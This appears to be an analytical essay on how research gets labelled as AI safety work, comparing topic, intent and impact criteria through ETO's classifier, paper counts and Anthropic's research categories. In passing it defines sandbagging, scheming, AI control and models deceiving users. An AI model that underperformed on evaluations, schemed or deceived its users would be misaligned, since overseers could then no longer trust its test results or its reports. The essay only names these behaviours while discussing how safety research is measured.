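# Labelling research as AI safety work: topic, intent and differential impact

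## What a safety label covers and the three criteria for giving it

AI safety research ordinarily means research intended to keep AI from causing harm. AI developers, research funders and regulators distinguish it from capabilities research, which improves AI systems' general performance or lowers their cost. The distinction affects what a company can report as its safety effort, which proposals a foundation funds and, under some proposed laws, which experiments remain legal. Nobody has the authority to decide which research counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that tracks published AI research, found no widely accepted standard when it set out to count safety papers, and it wrote its own definition, presented in *How we define AI safety tools*.

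Suppose a company trains its chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly with that model. Afterwards, the chatbot follows instructions more closely, insults fewer people and writes better code.

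Whether the project was safety research depends on whether the label refers to its topic, its intent or its effect on risk. Its topic probably qualifies, since *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a list by a postdoctoral researcher, gives RLHF as an example of teaching human-aligned objectives to models. The intent will vary from company to company. One team may want to stop the chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice while another wants more subscribers, and both could run the same code. People who know the technique well disagree about whether it has reduced the risk from AI. Richard Ngo notes in *Defining alignment research* that RLHF makes language models more obedient and also better at completing tasks.

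### The unit and the criteria

The labelling unit is the thing that receives the label, which can be a paper, a project, a team, a working hour or a computing job. The choice of unit can determine how much work counts as safety research, even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose the chatbot company publishes a paper with twenty pages on coding and two on refusing requests for help with weapons. ETO labels whole articles, and only by their main subject, so it would not count this paper as safety research. A company that labelled working hours would count the weeks somebody spent on the refusals. A company that labelled teams might count the entire paper if its writers worked in the safety department.

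Once the unit is fixed, there are three criteria in use for deciding its label.

Under the topic criterion, work counts as safety research if its subject is on an agreed list or fits an agreed description. An assessor reads the proposal or the paper, identifies the main subject and compares it with the list. The assessor doesn't need to interview anyone or wait for results.

Under the intent criterion, work counts as safety research if its aim is to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend roughly this definition for the whole field in *What Is AI Safety?*. The aim may be a person's or an employer's, and the two can differ. An engineer who merely enjoys the mathematics can work under a mandate to find dangerous failures, and an engineer who wants to reduce harm can work for an employer with a different aim. Anyone who applies the criterion has to decide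 whose aim counts and use that choice consistently.

Under the impact criterion, work counts as safety research if it reduces risk more than it adds to risk by advancing capabilities. Both effects are relative to what would have happened without the work, so a method that several other groups were about to publish anyway has little of either effect, however good it is. The criterion is based on *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to research on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. The guide introduces the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. It recommends measuring such gains alongside the safety gain, because a better score on a safety test does not establish that total risk has fallen.

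The three criteria concern, respectively, the content of the work, the aims of the researcher or institution behind it, and its consequences. Topic can serve as a proxy for impact, and many topic lists probably began that way. But such a list is a forecast of which subjects will lower risk, so it can go out of date even if everyone applies it correctly.

They also differ in when an assessor can know the answer.

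| Criterion | Before the work | During the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The proposal gives the subject | The subject may drift | The paper or code gives the subject |
| Intent | The proposal or mandate gives a stated aim, sincere or not | Choices about what to pursue offer some evidence | Earlier records help; later recollection is weak evidence |
| Impact | Only a forecast is possible | Early tests show some effects on the model | Tests show the effect on the model; the effect on risk may take years to appear |

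Impact is the hardest criterion to apply, because funders and regulators mostly have to decide before the research is done. Ngo argues that important research tends to connect several subfields in ways that become apparent only as the work proceeds, so even a careful forecast can miss the main effect. In the discussion under *Defining alignment research*, one reader replied that researchers can judge their own motives far more easily than the long-term impact of their work. That is surely true, but it is less clear that outsiders can also judge motives more easily than impact, since they have to rely on what is reported about those motives.

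### Other research areas where the criteria disagree

RLHF is the best-known example of research that can improve both safety and capabilities, but there are several others. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, may let engineers catch a model that is deceiving its users, and may also let them get more capable behaviour from it.

Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI output they could not reliably judge unaided. In one such method, debate, a person watches an AI system defend its answer against challenges from another system, usually a copy of itself, and judges which side did better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition of the scalable oversight problem and reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production. An assessor can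 easily name a debate paper's topic and can usually find its stated aim, but ten years after that definition, the paper's effect on risk is still mostly conjecture.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack. It depends on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test through prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. Without good elicitation, a low score may only mean that the evaluators elicited the capability poorly, or that the model was sandbagging, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as performing below its capabilities on an evaluation. But better methods of eliciting a model's hacking skill can also be used to make it hack better.

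### What counts as capabilities

"Capabilities" is a vague label for research, as "safety" is. The terms "capabilities" and "alignment" are clear enough when they describe an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and alignment as its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Ngo points out that these terms are harder to apply to research, because a single piece of research can change both.

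If capabilities research means anything that makes an AI system more useful to the people who buy it, then most alignment work is capabilities research. A chatbot that does what its user intends is more useful than one that doesn't, and no company wants to sell a chatbot that defames its customers. Alignment work would still be a small part of capabilities research, because faster chips, better training algorithms and the transformer (the network design behind most current language models) all made AI more useful without giving it better aims. But an auditor using this definition would classify nearly all of any laboratory's alignment work as capabilities research, and so would learn nothing about that particular laboratory.

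A loose definition of alignment causes a similar problem. If a system is aligned whenever it does what its user wants, then a chess program becomes better aligned by winning more games, and buying more computing power counts as alignment work. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both ends, describes capabilities work as enhancing and expanding the abilities of AI systems and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and aligned with human values. Reliability fits both descriptions. According to *The problem with the word alignment*, much of the disagreement is over progress on task reliability, which many mainstream researchers regard as alignment work and people in the core AI-risk community dismiss as safetywashing, that is, presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

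One way to separate alignment from capabilities is to define alignment very strictly. A commenter in the discussion *Alignment and capabilities* finds the distinction "not fuzzy at all", taking alignment to mean ensuring that the first AI able to wipe out humanity cares enough about people not to do so. This definition draws a sharp line, but it is of little help in labelling this year's papers because hardly any of them could be shown to meet it.

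A narrower definition of "capabilities" works better. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* uses "general capabilities" for abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. The definition is limited to typical cases because of the no free lunch theorem, which says that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every problem that can be defined, so "general" cannot sensibly mean "all tasks". If capabilities research means research that makes AI systems better or cheaper at tasks in general, alignment work may or may not qualify, and an assessor can check. Training a model to refuse requests for weapon designs may not change its scores in mathematics and programming. A method that halves the cost of training is capabilities research even if scores stay the same.

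Under this narrower definition, much AI research is neither safety nor capabilities work. Applications research, such as building a system that spots crop disease or sorts insurance claims, improves performance in a relatively narrow domain and is unlikely to carry over to others. Ngo argues that, for people worried about human-level AI, most machine-learning research is of this type, and that comparisons of the number of alignment researchers with the number of capabilities researchers are badly misleading when they ignore it. Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on safety, 150 on general capabilities and 800 on particular products. Its safety share, the fraction of its staff that carries the safety label, is 5 percent. The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is 1 to 3 if the product staff are counted separately, and 1 to 19 if they are counted as capabilities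 researchers, as a form with only two categories would require.

### What the label is for

The harm a wrong label does depends on how the label is used, and it is mildest in reporting. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, for example, found in 2024 that safety research was growing fast but was still "a drop in the bucket" of AI research overall. A developer can publish a similar figure for the share of its own research that is safety work. The more harmful mistake there is to count capabilities research as safety, because outsiders will then believe the company is more careful than it is, and the company has little incentive to correct them. A consistent bias does less damage than a change in the labelling rule. If a developer always overstates its share by a third, readers can still follow the trend, but if it starts counting RLHF as safety work, the share jumps even though its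 research hasn't changed.

Funders use the label to choose what to support. The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that makes research grants, includes outlining a set of technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce existential risk. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas. The same essay could therefore qualify for a safety grant and be missing from the count of safety papers. Both decisions would be correct, because a funder wants to find promising work and a statistician wants to count consistently. For a funder, rejecting useful work that no company would pay for is a worse mistake than accepting the wrong proposal, which wastes one grant, usually on something industry would have financed anyway. For publication, wrongly accepting a paper is the worse mistake. A journal or laboratory that holds back a harmless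 paper can release it next year, but it cannot recall a method that it published as safety work and that others then used to build stronger systems.

The label matters most where it would permit work under a restriction. A bill from US senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives penalties of up to 20 years in prison for violating or circumventing the pause and mentions no exemption for safety research. If legislators added one, every developer with a halted project would have a reason to describe it as safety research. Wrongly granting permission is the more serious mistake, because a single project can undo much of what the restriction achieved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*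 (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would restrict research that materially advances toward superintelligence. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of progress at the usual rate. Wrongly refusing permission also does harm, and it would affect more people than those the regulator refused, because the threat of prison would give researchers whose safety work lay anywhere near the line good reason to drop it.

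## Labelling by topic

Labelling by topic starts with a written description of the subject. For a few dozen grant proposals, a page of rules and two careful readers may be enough. For a large body of papers, the usual next steps are to list what the description includes and excludes, have people label a sample, measure how often they agree, train a classifier (a program that sorts papers automatically) on their labels, and check its errors on papers not used in training. The Emerging Technology Observatory has published all of these steps, so its definition is a good example.

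### ETO's definition

ETO counts research as safety research if it focuses on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. That definition alone would include most machine learning research, since a more accurate system performs its function better. ETO narrows it by counting only an article's main subject, which must bear "directly and proximately" on how deployed systems behave. A new variant of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model during training, would probably fail this test even if it improved accuracy, which has some relevance to robustness.

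ETO considers only side effects that result directly from a system's actions, so an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some governments would not qualify as safety research. This excludes much of what people worried about long-term risk would call safety research.

Assessors also have to decide what a system is for, which its makers often don't state. ETO tells assessors to assume that nobody intends what a reasonable outsider would condemn, so a credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates counts as having failed at its function. This brings some intent into a topic definition, but only that of whoever built or deployed the system, not the researcher's.

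ETO adds rules of thumb for particular subjects. Some of them separate articles that look very similar:

| Subject of the article | Usual label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs designed to fool a model | Safety | Robustness is on the list |
| Making a system follow a given definition of fairness | Safety | It changes how the system behaves |
| Which definition of fairness is best | Not safety | It is a normative argument |
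| Using AI to detect network intrusions | Not safety | The problem exists independently of AI |
| A poll of safety researchers | Not safety | It studies the research, not the systems |

Under other rules, policy papers and papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem are less likely to qualify, but they are not ruled out. ETO's assessors leave out articles whose subject is unclear.

ETO also treats an article as less likely to qualify if it stresses gains on benchmarks (standard performance tests). This rule is presumably meant to filter out capabilities research, but nearly all safety papers report scores too. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers and found that 93.8 percent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. An assessor therefore has to look at what a benchmark measures.

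### Agreement between coders

A definition is usable only if different people apply it the same way. According to ETO's *Documentation*, ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles from their titles and abstracts, and other researchers independently relabelled 256 of them. The two labels matched 75 percent of the time, so people at closely connected organisations disagreed about roughly 64 articles despite working from the same written definition.

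Even 75 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because coders agree on many papers by chance. Suppose each of two coders calls 30 percent of articles safety research and picks them at random. They will both choose "safety" for 9 percent and both choose "not safety" for 49 percent, which is 58 percent agreement with no skill at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

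Kappa is 0 for coders who do no better than chance and 1 for coders who always agree. With the 30 percent assumed here, ETO's coders would have a kappa of (0.75 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.40, just below the range usually described as moderate.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, reported much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.925 between two annotators who checked a sample of papers from three conferences. The annotators' task was probably easier. The filter they were checking kept papers on either safety or ethics, so a paper on the border between those fields could pass whether an annotator considered it safety or ethics.

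A high kappa means that coders applied one definition consistently, but another reasonable definition may still give very different labels. Silva compared the two projects' labels on papers that both had classified. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva gave only 27.3 percent the same label. Silva put another 31.0 percent in a separate class for reliability and explanation, 32.1 percent in general machine learning and the rest in ethics. Roytburg and Miller had included robustness and reliability in their definition, while Silva reserved the label for research on highly capable systems and the risks of misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. Both definitions are reasonable, and the choice between them affects the labels far more than careless coding does.

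### Training and checking a classifier

ETO's staff could not read every AI paper, so they used a method called weak supervision. Developers wrote labelling functions, simple rules whose outputs count as votes on whether an article is about safety. For example, a certain phrase in the abstract might count as a yes vote. The developers tested the rules on articles that people had already labelled and kept those whose votes were right at least 74 percent of the time, a measure called precision. Of the 83 rules they kept, 69 matched words, text patterns or dates and 14 used clusters of articles with similar wording.

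No single rule is reliable enough on its own, but most articles get votes from several rules. Software combined these votes into provisional labels, which ETO used to train its classifier. ETO then compared the classifier's output with human labels on a separate set of articles. Precision was 73.1 percent, so people had rejected more than a quarter of the articles that the classifier labelled as safety research. Recall was 79.8 percent, so the classifier missed about a fifth of the articles that people had accepted.

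These errors partly cancel when the labels are used to count articles. If people find 100 safety articles, a classifier with these scores finds about 80 of them and adds about 29 others, for a total of 109. An overcount of 9 percent is tolerable in a survey of the field, but the 49 wrong labels matter if a researcher's grant depends on how a single article is labelled.

The errors can also be worse in the full body of papers, because safety papers are rarer there than in the test set. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported ETO's estimate that safety papers made up less than 2 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022, whereas ETO had drawn some of its labelled articles from safety-relevant conferences and workshops. If 20 papers in 1,000 are about safety, a classifier that finds 16 of them and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the other 980 will accept about 26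 papers, about 10 of them wrongly. An auditor should therefore have people read a random sample of the papers the classifier accepted in actual use, along with a sample of those it rejected.

### A count of conference papers

Language models have made this procedure much less work, since they can apply a written definition directly. A count published in 2026 covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general capabilities, based on its title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety research. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

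The total depends heavily on two subjects that not everyone counts as AI safety work. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the papers, and alignment training, which includes RLHF, accounts for another 457.

| Subjects counted as safety | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects on the list | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without alignment training | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| Without interpretability | 1,671 | 3.0% |
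| Without either | 1,214 | 2.2% |
| Also without scalable oversight and dangerous-capability evaluation | 995 | 1.8% |

Someone who counts interpretability and alignment training as capabilities research will report about half the safety share that someone who counts them as safety research would report from the same labels. An auditor who reread the papers would find no error in either figure.

The evidence that the share grew is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size. If a stricter definition halved the 2026 share and left the 2019 share unchanged, the increase would still be more than twelvefold. Silva found a similar rise at ten conferences, from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. This adds less support than an independent measurement would, because both projects used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes. ETO's broader definition also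 points to growth, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes an especially big jump in 2023.

Conference counts leave out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The 2026 count found only nine papers on AI control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers). Because of these omissions, that low number is not good evidence that few people study the subject.

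### Choosing papers by institution or citation

Because no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, some researchers look for safety papers by institution. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 safety laboratories and from individual researchers. They used institutions to find papers but still excluded those that weren't focused on safety. Searching by institution brings in recent preprints that a count of conference papers would miss.

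A method that starts from known safety institutions now also risks overlooking most of the safety papers at these conferences. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available to the conference count, only 150 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on the count's list, compared with five of nine in 2019. Some links will have been missed.

Another way to find safety papers is to follow citations. The database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with about 350 papers. Its creator collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read those that seemed clearly to be about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, and its creator acknowledges a bias towards the original set. A new line of relevant research will be missing if it doesn't cite the established papers.

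### The 2024 mapping of company papers

Calculating what share of a company's research is safety work requires a complete list of its research, and even its published work is hard to collect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to collect the technical research on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They defined this as developing systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for certain words in titles, keeping papers whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They then read the titles and abstracts, and more of the paper when they were unsure.

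The first version of the mapping contained 61 papers because faulty code had excluded some. The corrected version used the same definition and contained 80. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were about mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out a model's internal computations in detail), and none were about AI control.

The list still had gaps after the correction. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the mapping, a reader, Arthur Conmy, checked the project's automated list against the output of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and found that about half of the team's work was missing. Delaney replied that most of the papers Conmy listed had none of the search terms in their titles and were not linked on the company's website. He declined to add them because correcting the list for only one company would have made the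 comparison inconsistent. That was reasonable for the comparison, but it knowingly left Google DeepMind's work undercounted.

The same exchange raised the problem of what counts as a paper. The mapping included Anthropic's interpretability updates because Anthropic's website presented them as papers, but it excluded blog posts by Google DeepMind's team that Conmy considered of comparable standard. Under such a rule, a company could raise its total by presenting its blog posts as papers.

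A company's safety share also depends on how much other research it publishes. If it publishes 20 safety items out of 50 one year and 25 out of 100 the next, its safety research has grown, but its share has fallen from 40 to 25 percent. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a marked downward trend for Anthropic and suggested that the company's capabilities staff may just have become more vocal. Published work can't show whether this explanation is right, so an auditor would have to sample the company's internal records.

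### How topic labels go wrong

Lists of subjects go out of date. *AI safety* (2020), a survey of publications up to 2019, searched for eleven subjects, including reward hacking, safe exploration and interruptibility. It did not search for dangerous-capability evaluation, AI control or scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims). By 2026 the conference count had a category for each of these. Broader categories, such as those in Ngo's grid of research types, may last longer, but they give an assessor less to check.

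Topics can also stay on a list after the reason for including them has weakened. Delaney and colleagues note that RLHF, for example, began as a safety technique. If an assessor decided that human feedback was now ordinary product development, Delaney and colleagues' count would fall from 80 papers to 49. Anyone who revises a list this way should also relabel the earlier years.

Even when the list of topics is current, many subjects have no clear boundary. Silva treats adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, as reliability research if the model is a narrow image classifier and as safety research if it is a large language model. Silva also places methods for learning from private data under ethics, but attacks that extract such data from a language model under safety. ETO would include the robustness work on both kinds of model and exclude most of the privacy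 work. Each rule is defensible, and an assessor needs some such rule, but a researcher could change a paper's class by running the same experiment on a different model.

Labels tend to follow vocabulary. "Alignment" can mean matching two medical images, and "bias" is a technical term in statistics. Roytburg and Miller began with 114 safety keywords, including "testing" and "validation". In a trial, the list caught 90.7 percent of known safety papers, but also 41.3 percent of papers it should have left out. A language model then removed almost half of the papers that the safety and ethics keywords had selected. Roytburg and Miller still counted keywords to decide how far each remaining paper belonged to safety or to ethics.

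Language models handle context better, but they still depend on researchers' wording. When Silva's two models disagreed about whether to keep a paper at the first stage, a human reader disagreed with the main model in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the main model had kept a paper the reader would have dropped, such as one on game theory that mentioned fairness only as a motivating example. Silva had designed this stage to keep doubtful papers so that a later stage could remove them.

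The most serious weakness of labelling by topic is that people can describe their work to fit the label. A team that has trained a model to carry out longer sets of instructions could truthfully report either higher completion rates on office tasks or fewer departures from what the user intended, and the second sounds like alignment research. People will choose their words this way if the label brings money or permission, but few will bother if it is only used for statistics.

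Asking how central safety is to a paper is of limited help. In Silva's later stage, a model judged from titles and abstracts whether safety or ethics was a side note, an equal goal or the main goal, and this removed nearly a third of the papers that had passed as safety research. But a researcher can make a side note look like the main goal by rewriting a few sentences of the abstract. Agreement between models was also only moderate, with a kappa of 0.46, although kappa tends to be low when most papers get the same label, and a human reader backed the main model in 29 of 34 disputes. Reading the experiments is a better check. If every result in the office-task paper is a completion rate, its main subject is task performance, whatever the abstract emphasises.

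### The reply that a list is public and repeatable

Defenders of topic labels can accept all of this and still point out that everyone can see the rule. A researcher can read the list before applying for a grant, and a rejected applicant can point to the line that the assessor misapplied. ETO also makes its labels public, and its *Documentation* for a companion dataset describes how it attaches them, including the AI safety label, to works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Conmy could find the missing papers only because Delaney and colleagues had put their list and code online instead of relying on a general impression of each company.

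This reply is strong when the label is used for reporting. A statistician can apply the same imperfect list to every year and every company, and a reader who disagrees with it can remove interpretability from the list and recalculate the total. The reply is weaker when researchers benefit from the label, because a public rule also shows them which words to use to get it.

Labels can change between runs even when the rule is published. Silva ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in their output, so the same prompt could produce a different label for a borderline paper on a second run. Anyone who labels papers with a language model should therefore record each paper's label, the stated reason and the exact model version, and label a sample twice to see how many labels change.

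## Labelling by intent

Labelling by intent can distinguish between two teams that run the same experiment for different reasons, which no list of topics can do. The assessor relies less on the wording of an abstract but has to find out what the researchers wanted to achieve, and they may have had several aims.

### Defining the field by its aim

The intent criterion roughly follows a definition from the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They expect many safety researchers to agree when asked. But they argue that in practice many of the same researchers use a narrower concept, which focuses on catastrophes from future systems and treats algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal or outside the field.

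They use conceptual engineering, asking which concept of "AI safety" it would be best to have rather than what people currently mean by the term. The answer depends on what the concept is for, and they give it two purposes. It should explain what makes the field's standard research programmes parts of one field, and its use should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. The first purpose stops them from simply changing the subject, although they accept that the best concept may include some work that people haven't thought of as safety research and exclude some that people have.

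One rival view is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in built systems, estimating how likely they are and reducing the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this view either repeats their own definition or is too narrow. It repeats their definition if it means only that safety researchers try to prevent harm. If it means that safety researchers must use engineering methods, it excludes work that clearly belongs to the field, such as the philosophical debate over whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to seek power. It would also exclude proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. A developer could also profess a commitment to safety while ignoring theoretical work on autonomous systems, whose dangers have no precedent in traditional safety engineering.

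I find no easy way out of the dilemma for anyone who wants engineering methods to define the field.

The other rival definition limits AI safety to catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models, and that small and large harms often have a common cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. They add that two papers could report similar experiments while only one linked them to future systems, and the narrower definition would then favour the paper with the right framing. This objection is fair, but a version of it applies to their own definition. If one team runs an experiment to reduce harm and another runs it to win customers, a definition based on aims also separates the two, even though their papers may be identical.

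Their definition is broad, but it excludes some ethical work on AI. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application, and researchers develop a way to tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. This isn't safety research if they do it because people are owed an explanation, but using similar techniques to find and correct a model's harmful behaviour is. The definition also excludes most work on whether those who wield power through AI do so legitimately, and on how AI could help people flourish.

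The argument from the second purpose, reducing harm, is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much they are expected to reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first community reduces harm most effectively because it alone ranks every project by the measure used to compare the three. But expected harm reduction is a forecast of impact, and their definition goes by intent, so it includes even a hopeless project that sincerely aims to reduce harm. The first community's advantage comes from how it ranks projects, and it could rank them that way whatever it called the field.

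### Bounding a field and accounting for resources

Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundaries of AI safety research because they influence what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. They recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders consider proposals that never mention catastrophe. A broad boundary suits these purposes because inviting someone to a conference does little harm if their work turns out to be marginal.

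Reporting the share of research that counts as safety work requires a stricter boundary, because overcounting is a worse mistake than undercounting in such reports. It also requires categories that don't overlap, so that the shares add up to the total. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one project to belong to several fields, which is sensible when defining fields but makes it awkward to divide a budget among them.

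A hypothetical company divides 100 units of research computing power among training a new general model (70), training that model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (20), and testing it for deception (10). Its managers wanted the instruction training both to prevent harm and to sell more subscriptions. If projects can carry two labels, the company reports 30 units of safety and 90 of capabilities, for a total of 120. If each project gets one label, the safety share is either 10 or 30 percent, depending on which motive the assessor considers the main one. Splitting the mixed work equally gives 20 percent, but nobody has a way to measure how much each motive contributed.

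The definition is also so broad that a company could cut its research on catastrophic risk, spend the same amount on filtering insults and report an unchanged safety share. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a related worry, that work on catastrophic risk would lose priority under their definition. They answer that it would keep its priority if it had more merit than other efforts to reduce harm, though they suspect that it doesn't. This answer may satisfy a funder who can compare the merits, but someone reading a company's total would need separate figures for different kinds of harm.

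### Choosing whose aim counts, and which aim

The assessor must first choose whose aim counts. Researchers' own aims are a poor basis for accounts, because colleagues on one project may disagree and the label could change when somebody resigns. A company's aim is usually too general to distinguish between its projects, since all of them qualify if its mission is to make AI go well and none do if its mission is to earn a profit. A funder's aim works for a grant with a stated purpose but works badly for an investment, because most investors want a return whatever the laboratory studies.

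The remaining option is to use the intent of the manager, or whoever chose to spend resources on this project instead of another. This is probably the best choice for a safety share, which is meant to describe how an organisation allocates its resources. Another advantage is that managers often have to give reasons when they ask for money or computing power.

The assessor must then decide whether safety has to be the main aim or only one of several. Accepting any safety aim lets in nearly all work on reliability, and much else. Requiring a main aim is stricter, and the assessor can apply this test more precisely by asking whether the project would have gone ahead at this size without the safety reason, and whether it would have done so without the commercial one. If the project needed the safety reason but not the commercial one, safety was the main aim. If either reason alone would have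 been enough, the motives are mixed, and a separate category is more accurate than a forced choice.

The most important choice is whether to count immediate or ultimate aims. A project's immediate aim is what it will deliver if it succeeds, such as a test for deception or a larger model. Its ultimate aim is what people hope to do with the result. Suppose the company in the example above says it trains general models to study their safety. If ultimate aims count, the 70 units of general training also become safety research, and the safety share rises to 100 percent even though the work is the same.

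There is a serious argument for counting ultimate aims. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why safety researchers need large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and methods such as debate work only on large models. To study a model's internal computations or retrain it, researchers also need more access than ordinary customers have. If this is right, a rule based on immediate aims leaves out work that safety research depends on. A cancer charity likewise counts its microscopes as spending on cancer research, but it doesn't sell them, and they don't cause cancer. A large model may be both the company's main product and the source of the danger, so its training should be listed separately in the accounts, even if safety researchers use the model.

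### Anthropic's three categories

In the same 2023 document, Anthropic sorted its research projects into three categories, which fit an immediate-aim rule fairly well.

| Category | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Making AI systems generally better at any sort of task | More efficient language models; better reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Alignment capabilities | Developing training methods that make systems more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable | RLHF; debate; Constitutional AI, which trains a model with a written set of principles |
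| Alignment science | Finding out whether systems are really aligned and how well alignment methods work | Mechanistic interpretability; red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour |

Only the capabilities category is explicitly defined by what the research is "aimed at". Alignment capabilities is implicitly defined by aim too, since a training method belongs there because of what its developers want it to do to a model. Alignment science is closer to a topic category, since it covers a set of questions whether researchers study them out of curiosity or out of worry about catastrophe. Anthropic placed some of its honesty research on the border between the two alignment categories.

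None of the categories depends on ultimate aims. Anthropic wrote that its capabilities work produces the models that its alignment researchers study, but still called it capabilities work. It was less strict about RLHF. It argued that RLHF "really" was safety research because later methods built on it, better-behaved models could help alignment researchers, and other developers would have an incentive to invest in safety once they saw that safety made models more valuable. These are mostly claims about consequences, so they support the label more under the impact criterion than under the intent criterion.

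Anthropic no longer uses the three categories to organise its public account of its research. By November 2026, it was presenting its work by team, with interpretability separate from alignment. It divided alignment into "Alignment training" and "Evaluation and oversight", which is close to the old division between alignment capabilities and alignment science. The older name was still in use in January 2026, when Anthropic had a job advertisement online for a research engineer on "Alignment Science".

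Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company put safety work at about 6 percent of its research and development computing for the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In 2023 Anthropic had called the need for safety research on the most advanced systems a major reason for its existence. If all work that ultimately served that aim counted as safety work, the figure would be close to 100 percent, so the company is evidently using a much narrower rule.

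### The scaling work at OpenAI

The early work on scaling language models at OpenAI is a hard test for the intent criterion, because the people who did it say they had safety reasons, yet it greatly advanced capabilities. In 2019, several future founders of Anthropic developed scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Anthropic says that the same team then led the effort to train GPT-3, which it describes as arguably the first modern large language model, and that the scaling laws partly justified this effort.

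The founders have given their reasons several times. In a footnote to the 2023 document, Anthropic says that "another underlying motivation" was to move towards AIs that could read and write, because experimenting with human values would be easier on such systems. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation filmed in 2024, one co-founder went further and called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Another speaker added that the scaling work belonged to the safety team that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had started at OpenAI. The team believed that forecasting AI trends would help get safety taken seriously.

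An assessor should label the scaling laws and GPT-3 separately, because a forecast and a model are different products. The possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Scaling laws | Training GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers had some safety aim | Safety | Safety |
| Safety was the researchers' main aim | Unclear | Safety by the 2024 account, unclear by the 2023 one |
| The team responsible had a safety mandate | Safety | Safety |
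| The company's main aim was safety | Unclear | Unclear |
| The ultimate aim was safety | Safety | Safety |
| The immediate aim was to reduce harm | Probably not safety | Not safety |

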